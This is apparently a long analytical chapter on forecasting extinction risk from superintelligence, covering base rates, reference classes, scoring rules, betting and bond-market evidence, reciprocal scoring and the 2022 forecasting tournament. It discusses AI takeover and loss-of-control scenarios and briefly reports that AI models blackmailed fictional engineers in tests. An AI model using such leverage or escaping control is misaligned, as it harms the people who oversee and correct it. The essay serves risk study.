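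In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this problem affects not only the interpretation of probability as a frequency but also the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. Rosa is free to believe her chance is 1% or 20%. But if she wants her belief to guide a decision about insurance, it should reflect the accident statistics, so she again has to choose among them. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional, so that Rosa has one chance given her age and another given her mileage. This explains how all the figures can be right, but she still has to decide which to use.

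Insurers have enough customers to test different groupings on past claims and keep the ones that predict best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a grouping across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual. Doctors face the same limit with a single patient. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which facts should constrain our beliefs. The book's claim is also about a single case, and there are no earlier superintelligences on which to test a grouping.

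### A hundred harmless inventions

In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander mentions past inventions as an obvious starting point. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everyone, so the base rate seems to be about 0%.

A hundred safe inventions don't prove that the next one is safe, however. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a rate from such a record. He began by treating every possible rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance that n inventions in a row spare humanity is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each rate by that chance and taking the average gives

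$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of times something happened and two to the number of chances it had, then divides the first by the second. For something that has never happened in n = 100 chances, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. FutureSearch's researchers made the same adjustment when they estimated how many of their automatically written questions were faulty.

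The 1% estimate depends on choices that look minor. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses a starting assumption that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, which yields 1/(2n + 2) for n inventions, or about 0.5% for a hundred. He also counts only inventions that someone might have feared would end humanity. Counting them one by one gives 0.6%, but sorting them into about nine broad categories gives 5%, because that leaves fewer safe cases.

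The record is also compatible with a much greater danger. If each major invention had a 4.5% chance of ending humanity, people would still have a 1% chance of surviving a hundred of them. And any such list would show zero extinctions, because nobody would be left to compile it after one.

Anyone who starts from past inventions assumes that a superintelligence resembles a plow or a printing press in the ways that matter. People stayed in charge of those inventions and could stop using them. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander accepts that it is a reason to start with a low probability that most technologies have been harmless. But he thinks AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts, so a forecaster can't treat it as a typical invention.

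### Species that met a more capable one

Alexander responds to the comparison with inventions by proposing a different reference class. He suggests that a humanlike species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* led to *Homo erectus*, and that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time. Given 12 out of 12 cases, Laplace's rule puts the probability of the same outcome next time at 13/14, or 93%.

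The starting probability determines how strong the arguments need to be. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 1/102 can reach 90% only with evidence that is about 900 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while someone who starts at 93% is already above 90% without further evidence.

Alexander uses the 93% to illustrate what LessWrong users call "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a reference class that favors its own view. He doesn't endorse the figure. The dozen cases are also weak evidence, because some of the older species may have gradually evolved into the newer ones, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA.

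Freitas-Groff looks instead at what happened to other animals. About half of the world's megafauna species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans reached their habitats, which suggests a base rate of 50%. But he knows of no other great ape that has caused such extinctions, so he also divides the figure by the eight living great ape species, which gives 6%. Dividing by about 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The right divisor depends on whether chimpanzees have the same kind of advantage over other animals as humans do. Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

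Starting the estimate from how other species fared against humans means assuming that superior intelligence largely decides which species survive. The comparison may exaggerate the danger because developers choose how to train an AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. It may also understate the danger because a superintelligence could outthink people by more than people outthink apes.

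Speed is another difference. The megafauna extinctions spread over some 36,000 years, while a question about the book's claim might allow five years. Freitas-Groff splits his weight equally between the view that a superhuman AI would act no faster than a new species and the view that its speed depends on how much computation it performs. His average for the species comparisons is 1.6% in the first ten years and 6.7% in the first fifty.

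### First attempts, false alarms and earlier AI

Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve and repair once it has left. Such projects have a mixed record. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself within a minute of liftoff in 1996, and SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed on its first three launches. But the first nuclear reactor worked as planned in 1942, and the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded. Two of these four projects failed at first, but a different selection could give a different rate.

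This comparison assumes that developers can't rehearse the dangerous part safely. It also helps estimate only whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. Most failed rockets kill nobody, so a forecaster needs other past cases to estimate how many people a failed superintelligence would kill.

Skeptics often start from past predictions of doom, all of which have failed. This record has the same flaw as the list of inventions, because if one of the predictions had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The record can also include warnings that prevented the disasters they predicted. For example, the ozone layer survived because governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it.

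Most prophets of doom named a date, which then passed. The book's claim instead depends on someone building superintelligence with current methods, which hasn't happened yet. Two closer matches are the fears that the first nuclear test, in 1945, would set the atmosphere on fire and that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. In both cases people went ahead and survived. With zero disasters in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 chance of disaster in the next, but that figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. These cases are reassuring only if the people building AI know as much about it as the physicists knew about their experiments. The physicists could calculate from well-tested theories that the danger was negligible, while the claim's "current methods" condition limits it to builders who have nothing comparable.

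The estimate could also start from AI's own record of incidents. In 2023 Freitas-Groff searched a database of AI incidents and found that about one in nine major AI companies had a reported "critical" incident, a category that includes near misses and serious disruption. To estimate the chance of eight billion deaths, he fitted several statistical curves to the few deaths on record. The estimates ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000 a year, depending on the curve, and none of the curves fitted the data properly. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects such an exercise to produce a very low number that describes only current AI.

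More incidents have happened since 2023, and Anthropic's models have blackmailed fictional engineers in tests. These cases are useful evidence about how often AI acts against its developers' wishes, but they provide little evidence about whether people could regain control of a superintelligence, because people have had the advantage so far.

### The wording selects the class

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that human extinction from AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability. Anyone who writes resolution criteria chooses among such descriptions, perhaps without noticing.

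Which past cases are relevant depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. Freitas-Groff treats governments and corporations as agents that are smarter than any individual. They control a large share of the world's resources and haven't killed everyone. They are a fair comparison if "superintelligence" means something that outthinks each person separately, but not if it means something "smarter than humanity collectively".

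The phrase "with current methods" also affects which past cases are relevant. A question about the first rocket SpaceX could build with its 2006 methods would start from the three failures of the Falcon 1. A question about any SpaceX rocket, built at any time, would include the Falcon 9, which has succeeded on about 99% of its launches. Similarly, the claim about current methods is comparable to first attempts, while the book's title also covers systems from builders who have learned from experience. SpaceX could learn from its failures because it survived them, so even for the broader claim, using experienced builders as past cases requires a reason to think that AI developers would get useful practice before a failure became unsurvivable.

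Changing the outcome can move the base rate even when the class stays the same, as Freitas-Groff's figures for American products show:

| Class | Serious outcome | Milder outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Withdrawn for safety: 1.4% | Any safety problem after approval: 32% |
| Car models | Recalled with a risk of death: 8% | Recalled for any reason: 59% |

If a superintelligence with hidden flaws is like a new drug with hidden side effects, a forecaster's starting estimate might be more than 20 times higher for "catastrophe" than for "everyone dies".

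Freitas-Groff finds a similar gap across all his classes. His starting points for the probability of human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His starting points for the share of humanity's resources that such AI would control run from 5% to 60%. The comparison suggests that there are more historical precedents for losing control than for dying out, although a share of resources is not the probability of an AI takeover.

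### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that no choice of class can rescue these estimates. They compare AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no such record and no such theory. In the authors' view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. (The book's claim assumes the first, so only the second matters here.)

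That leaves the forecaster's judgment. Others might trust it because of a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are evenly spread, only one question in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and the error adds at most 0.01², or 0.0001, to the expected Brier score on that question. Luck affects scores so much more than this that, if the two forecasters answered separate sets of questions, it would take about a trillion questions before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

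The trillion figure comes partly from that setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by our rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough. No one will answer that many, so the practical point still holds. That point matters most when choosing between 1% and one in a million, and much less when choosing between 10% and 90%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor one. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that this prediction is no easier to support than the ones they reject.

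### Evidence that fits both views

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, uses Bayesian reasoning to reach a related conclusion. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same number from the available evidence. The probability of a giant asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of orbits make everyone's estimates converge.

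The essay argues that the evidence about AI so far fits both the safe and the deadly theories. Ben and Clara give a 10% and a 90% chance, respectively, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. If some evidence were a thousand times likelier on Ben's view, Clara would drop to about 1% and they would nearly agree. But both of them expected people to survive 2026, when nobody had a superintelligence. Survival that year was equally likely on either view, so it gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

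Some evidence may even widen the disagreement between Clara and Ben. Suppose a new model finds a great many unknown security flaws in software. Clara could conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while Ben could see a warning that will prompt governments to act, so each would become more confident in their original view.

Even ideal reasoners could have this problem, according to the essay. Two such reasoners might each halve a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to state it in their own language. If a theory takes ten more bits in the first reasoner's language than in the second's, the first gives it about a thousandth of the weight that the second does. The length of a translation between the languages limits how far apart the reasoners can be, so their numbers aren't arbitrary, but the limit may still allow very large differences.

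This explains well why years of argument have changed so few minds. The essay goes too far when it claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not change the starting beliefs. If one of those AIs were a superintelligence built with current methods, Clara's view would be refuted. Her theory may also predict things about weaker systems, such as how well their training holds up in unfamiliar situations, and laboratories can check those predictions now.

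The essay recommends that people on both sides name an observable precursor, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and agree beforehand on which way it would move their estimates.

Another part of the essay argues that any workable test for the "permanent loss of humanity's potential" will misclassify some futures, because permanence causes the same problem here as in Greaves's dictatorship example. A forecast that "everyone dies within five years" avoids this problem.

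### Estimating without an agreed class

Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that society should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee its effects, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was safe just because they had no base rate for it. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many harmless motives the person writing the list could invent.

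This defeats the step from "we can't know" to "it will be fine", but it doesn't supply a number. Alexander says that someone with no information about a statement should give it 50%, but that has a similar flaw. "Everyone dies" gets one half if the alternative is "not everyone dies", and one third if the alternatives are "some die" and "nobody dies". His better point is that people do know some relevant things and can weigh them to reach a number.

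**Mixing several classes** keeps the estimate from depending on just one. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the inventions (1%) and the successor species (93%) gets an average of 47%. Giving the inventions nine times as much weight lowers the average to 10%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which turns the 47% into 26%. Freitas-Groff's own averages for extinction within fifty years are 3.8% by the ordinary method and 0.03% by the geometric one.

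He concedes that the weights are subjective, but doesn't think this reduces the exercise to each side picking the class that suits it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and seeing them together shows which ones a person must rely on to reach an extreme answer. Most of his classes give some reason for concern, but few support a chance of extinction above one half. A reader who wants to defend the book's "very high probability" therefore has to rely heavily on a few comparisons, or on arguments that don't come from base rates.

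**Modeling the mechanism** means splitting the claim into steps and estimating each one, as Carlsmith does with his six premises. Nobody has a base rate for extinction by superintelligence, but there is evidence for some of the steps, such as how often companies release products with known flaws or how often an AI behaves differently once it leaves testing. The forecaster still has to judge the steps that have no precedent, and mistakes in one step can carry over to the others.

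**Reporting a range** shows how uncertain those steps are. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, Bates estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. But he warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Different beliefs can produce the same average risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case the risk is 91%. The average is 10%. A colleague might put the risk at 10% either way. The two should accept the same bets on the outcome, but only the first has much reason to pay for research into how hard alignment is. Forecasters should give the average, which a scoring rule such as Brier's requires, along with the separate estimates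 behind it.

### A clean question with no starting point

None of these difficulties prevents a question from resolving cleanly. "Will anyone be alive on Earth one year after the starship lands?" passes the clairvoyance test, although nobody knows where to begin estimating the answer. Nor does having plenty of past data make a question precise. Epidemiologists have decades of data on measles, but the question about the CDC's case count still needed detailed resolution rules.

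Skeptical and concerned forecasters often start from different classes of past cases, even when a question is worded precisely enough that they all answer the same one. If each forecaster named a starting class and explained how far they moved their estimate from it and why, their answers would show whether they disagree about which past cases to compare AI with or about what makes AI different.

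## How can forecasters be rewarded when a "yes" leaves nobody to pay them?

A forecaster who predicts that everyone will die can't collect a prize for being right. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to a firm asking a consultant how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, it won't pay, so the consultant has a strong incentive to answer zero, whatever the real risk.

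The Brier score has the same problem. It normally rewards honesty, because the expected score is lowest when the reported probability q equals the probability p that the forecaster believes. This is true even if the organizers score only one question in ten, chosen at random, because that shrinks every expected score by the same factor. Extinction, however, removes the score only when the answer is yes. What remains is

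$$(1-p)\,q^2,$$

which is lowest when q is zero, for any p below 1. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore report 0%, even if she believes 90%.

### Shares that nobody can cash

Suppose a prediction market sells "yes" shares that pay $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 and "no" shares that pay $1 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, the shares are worth the following to someone who keeps them until the end:

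| Trader's probability of extinction | "Yes" share | "No" share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $0.99 |
| 50% | $0 | $0.50 |
| 99% | $0 | $0.01 |

A "yes" share pays nothing if people survive, and if they don't, it pays a dollar that nobody can spend. Someone can buy "no" at 95 cents only if someone else buys "yes" at 5 cents, and the payoffs in the table give nobody a reason to buy "yes". The price of "yes" should therefore fall toward zero whether or not traders expect extinction, so a low price is weak evidence that they think it unlikely.

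One Manifold market counts humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left, but that barely improves a trader's chance of living to collect. With 8.2 billion people alive, a randomly chosen trader would have less than one chance in 1.6 million of being among the survivors.

Prices on real markets are often well above zero. Traders may hope to sell their "yes" shares at a profit if other people become more worried, or they may just want to express an opinion. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets of this kind, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. A commenter replied that traders can't benefit when such shares resolve yes, so the markets are really polls in which people with more play money get more votes. If so, a high price is also weak evidence about the risk.

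Forecasters on Metaculus build a public record of scores instead of betting money, and the platform encourages them to report their true beliefs on questions about extinction. The incentive to answer zero remains, but ignoring it does little harm to a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.15 over 300 questions. If she gives extinction 90% and people survive, the new score of 0.81 worsens her average only to 0.152, perhaps decades from now. A trader who bet on the same belief would lose the whole stake. Metaculus's 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI is thus better evidence of what its forecasters believe than a market price of one cent would be. But they also had little to gain from researching the answer.

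### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist can benefit from a bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

The two men also wrote resolution criteria. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if an AI is keeping them captive. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If either man dies before 2030, his heirs take over the bet, but Yudkowsky's heirs owe nothing unless they inherited more than $200 from him.

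The bet is worth taking for a pessimist whose probability of losing the world is high enough. Let p be that probability and r the annual interest rate after inflation. Yudkowsky receives $100 now and repays $200 about 13 years later if the world survives, so he breaks even when

$$100=(1-p)\times\frac{200}{(1+r)^{13}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

At a real interest rate of zero, the break-even probability is 50%. At 2% it is about 35%, because Yudkowsky can invest the $100 while he waits. At 5.5% it is roughly zero, since the invested $100 would double in 13 years. That is why Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

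Caplan has the same break-even point, so at 2%, both men expect to gain if Yudkowsky's probability is above 35% and Caplan's is below it. The bet can't show whether Yudkowsky believed 40% or 99%. It may not even show that he was above 35%, because he also had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world from ending.

Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If he thinks Yudkowsky has a 10% chance of defaulting, his break-even probability falls from 35% to 28%. With a 20% chance of default, it falls to 19%, and above about 35%, the bet is bad for Caplan even if he is certain the world will survive. Default risk also makes a pessimist's acceptance harder to interpret, since someone who doesn't intend to repay should take the money whatever they think about AI. Caplan could demand a $200 deposit, but then Yudkowsky would have less to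 spend before the end of the world than if he hadn't bet.

Caplan announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. With less than four years to wait and a 2% interest rate, the bet breaks even if the probability of the world ending is about 46%. For Colbourn, the bet is like borrowing at more than 18% a year above inflation.

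Both bets are about whether AI ends the world by a set date, so they also depend on how soon anyone builds a superintelligence. To remove that dependence, the bettors could agree to call off the bet if nobody has built one by the deadline, in which case the pessimist would return the advance with interest. The break-even figures would then apply to the probability of extinction given that someone builds one.

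Caplan adds that people who really expected AI to kill them would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom by 2030 still expects a 50% chance of having to live with the debt. Extra spending also tends to bring less enjoyment the more they have already spent.

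### Would interest rates reveal expected doom?

If many people did want to borrow for this reason, interest rates throughout the economy would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that forecasters can therefore look for signs of expected doom in the bond market. In an earlier blog post, they set out the reasoning with a standard formula from economics:

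$$r=\rho+\sigma g.$$

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might not live to see it), g is expected economic growth, and σ is how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. Suppose a person thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and expects the same income if it doesn't. If she borrows $10 at 0%, she expects to repay only $5. She would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

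Chow and colleagues applied the idea to published forecasts in which the annual chance of transformative AI rises from 2% to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. Their model then predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably further away than those forecasts suggest, or investors are making an enormous mistake.

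Even if the theory is right, interest rates are very weak evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because people have as little reason to save if they expect to be rich soon as if they expect to die soon. When the researchers raised the assumed chance of misaligned transformative AI from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Clara puts the chance of extinction after superintelligence at 90% and Ben puts it at 10%, but they would expect almost the same interest rate if they agreed on when superintelligence would arrive.

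Critics also doubt that investors have considered transformative AI. One commenter argued that prices reflect only the reasoning traders have done, and that almost none of them think about the probability of transformative AI when they trade bonds. Others replied that, if so, anyone who did could make vast profits. But a trader who bets on rising rates profits only if rates rise before everyone dies. The researchers concede this problem for a sudden catastrophe, but point out that borrowing to spend now would make sense even then.

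The direction of the effect is uncertain too. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates* (Decker, 2025) suggests that AI might invent things so good that people would save more now to buy them later, which would push rates down. Fear of a survivable disaster can also lower rates, because people save in case it happens.

Recent evidence is hard to fit to the simple theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

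On the simplest reading, the average release lowered either the growth in people's spending that investors expected or the annual chance they gave to an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the whole effect came from extreme outcomes, that chance fell by about 0.1 percentage points per release. Thirty such falls would add up to about three points, so unless the chance rose again between releases, investors must have started with at least 3% a year, which seems very high. The researchers describe other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save a lot, and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The bond market seems to react to AI, but nobody can yet translate its reaction into a probability that everyone dies.

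### Manifold's workarounds

Some Manifold users have tried to solve this problem by rewarding people only in futures with survivors. One market, *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, asked what would have contributed to humanity's survival. Its creator canceled it after about a week and returned everyone's play money so that it wouldn't be tied up for decades. In 2060, the creator or another moderator is supposed to reopen the market, restore the original bets, and pay out according to how experts grade each answer.

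This deals with the long wait, but it removes most of the immediate cost of a bad bet. One trader complained that people could promote nonsense without consequences, whereas in an ordinary long-running market they would lose money as news came out against their position. The creator later called it a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had produced much insight. It also doesn't estimate how likely survival is, so it can't test the book's claim.

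Another market, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, is about probability. Its creator plans to poll experts in 2100, including any superintelligences that exist, on what chance people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. If the experts say 60%, those who bet on a high number will profit even though humanity survived.

The obvious worry is hindsight bias, since everyone who answers will have survived. One commenter expected it to be "enormous", but someone replied that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without that much bias. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette still knows the risk was one in six, because they know how many chambers the gun has. Experts in 2100 could judge the 2023 risk this way only if they understood why AI had turned out to be safe and whether it could easily have gone otherwise.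 They would also have to ignore everything people learned after 2023. The market has 17 traders and very little money at stake, so its 38% is of little use as a forecast.

### Paying people to predict each other

Organizers can pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome if they can score the forecasts against something else. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting people with excellent forecasting records, dividing them into two groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closest predictions win prizes as soon as everyone has answered. A forecaster who thinks the other group will work hard to find the truth should do the same, because that is the best way to predict its median.

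The researchers tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the people whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers drew the winners at random. The median errors, on a scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' answers thus worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome, and both worked better than a lottery. On a second measure, which also used people's estimates of their own uncertainty, the Brier group did slightly better.

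Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite the proposed method, because the participants predicted a separate panel that they probably considered more accurate than themselves. Two equally skilled groups predicting each other might behave differently. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because nobody could observe what each policy would have done.

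Karger and colleagues give an example of how rewarding forecasters for agreement can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million. They could also all answer 100 million after a quick web search, or zero without thinking, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and all expect research to lead to the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

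People who disagree about AI expect research to lead to different answers. If Clara has to predict the forecast of a group of people like Ben, she scores best by reporting 10%, even though she believes 90%. Private information causes a related problem, since a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other group won't know. The researchers propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

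Large teams don't protect against a mistake that everyone shares. If both groups base their forecasts on past inventions, and those are a bad guide to superintelligence, their forecasts will match and everyone will earn a high score for the same wrong answer. Choosing forecasters with good records helps only if skill on short-range questions carries over to this one. The best answer would also depend heavily on which group a person was paid to predict, since in Karger's tournament the experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

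In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues nonetheless recommend reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity, as a supplement to ordinary scores. That seems right, because reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to study a question that would otherwise pay nothing, though it can't show that their answers are correct.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to reward people for stating their own view. It asks everyone two questions, such as "Is the book's claim more likely true than false?" and "What share of the others will say yes?" People score points for predicting the shares accurately, and also for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part of the score is

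$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric one. If 30% of people say yes but the group predicted 15%, each yes earns ln 2, or about 0.69. Each no earns ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19.

Honesty is the best strategy because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the claim will usually expect more people to agree with it than a skeptic would. She therefore expects the whole group, which includes skeptics, to underestimate how many people share her view, and this makes "yes" her best answer. The argument assumes that everyone starts with the same background beliefs and that the others answer honestly. The method also needs a fairly large group, and its original form works only for multiple-choice questions, so a forecaster would have to pick from set ranges of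 probabilities.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most studies of the truth serum didn't explain it to participants, but told them that honest answers would earn the most. That promise works surprisingly well, whatever the formula behind it. In one experiment, people who actually gave money away donated 44% of their earnings. People answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%, but those who had been told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%.

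People who understand the rules may cheat. In a simpler game that rewarded participants for matching each other's reports, they quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. Even if the truth serum works perfectly, it rewards only sincerity, so a group that sincerely believes something false will score as well as one that is right.

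### How LEAP misreported a prediction about experts

Scoring forecasters against other people's judgments can also confuse those who report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred AI experts, on topics including AI risks, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported in November 2025 as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a percentage of the panel.

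Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute had also left out the words "best matching", which Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed to restore. But Murphy cited the work on reciprocal scoring to defend calling the numbers probabilities, and said that asking about the panel's future opinion let the institute reward accurate answers.

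The blogger titotal then worked through how far apart the numbers could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

$$0.23\times 0.9+0.77\times 0.2\approx 36\%.$$

The real question was about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks the rapid scenario has a 23% chance of happening, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If LEAP scores her by squared error, her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 36%. If it scored her by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely result. Under either rule, she should report a number other than the 23% she believes.

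By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The change affected only one of 18 questions, but nobody can now tell how many participants misread that question. At least one, a superforecaster, admitted to doing so. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probability and then, separately, for a prediction about the panel. The institute could use the first answer to report what the experts believed and score the second in 2030.

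## How much disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question?

In 2022, a large group of forecasters in Karger's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered the same precisely worded question about human extinction from AI. The organizers had already settled the definitions, so most of the remaining disagreement was about AI rather than what the terms meant.

### The 2022 tournament

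The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats. (Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the organizers, reverses these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams to exchange arguments and revise their answers. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasons and used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

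The median forecasts of the superforecasters and about 30 AI experts were as follows:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

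The two groups disagreed much less about the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction than about the chance of extinction. For 2100, dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% out of 2.13%) and 25% for the experts (3% out of 12%). Dividing medians gives only an approximation, but most of the gap seems to be about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

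Participants who gave low numbers often argued that killing nearly everyone would be very hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Others replied that an AI might design a new pathogen.

The experts may not have been typical of their field. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, which may have drawn answers toward that number. Some participants later complained that others had made little effort, and one recalled a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

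### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

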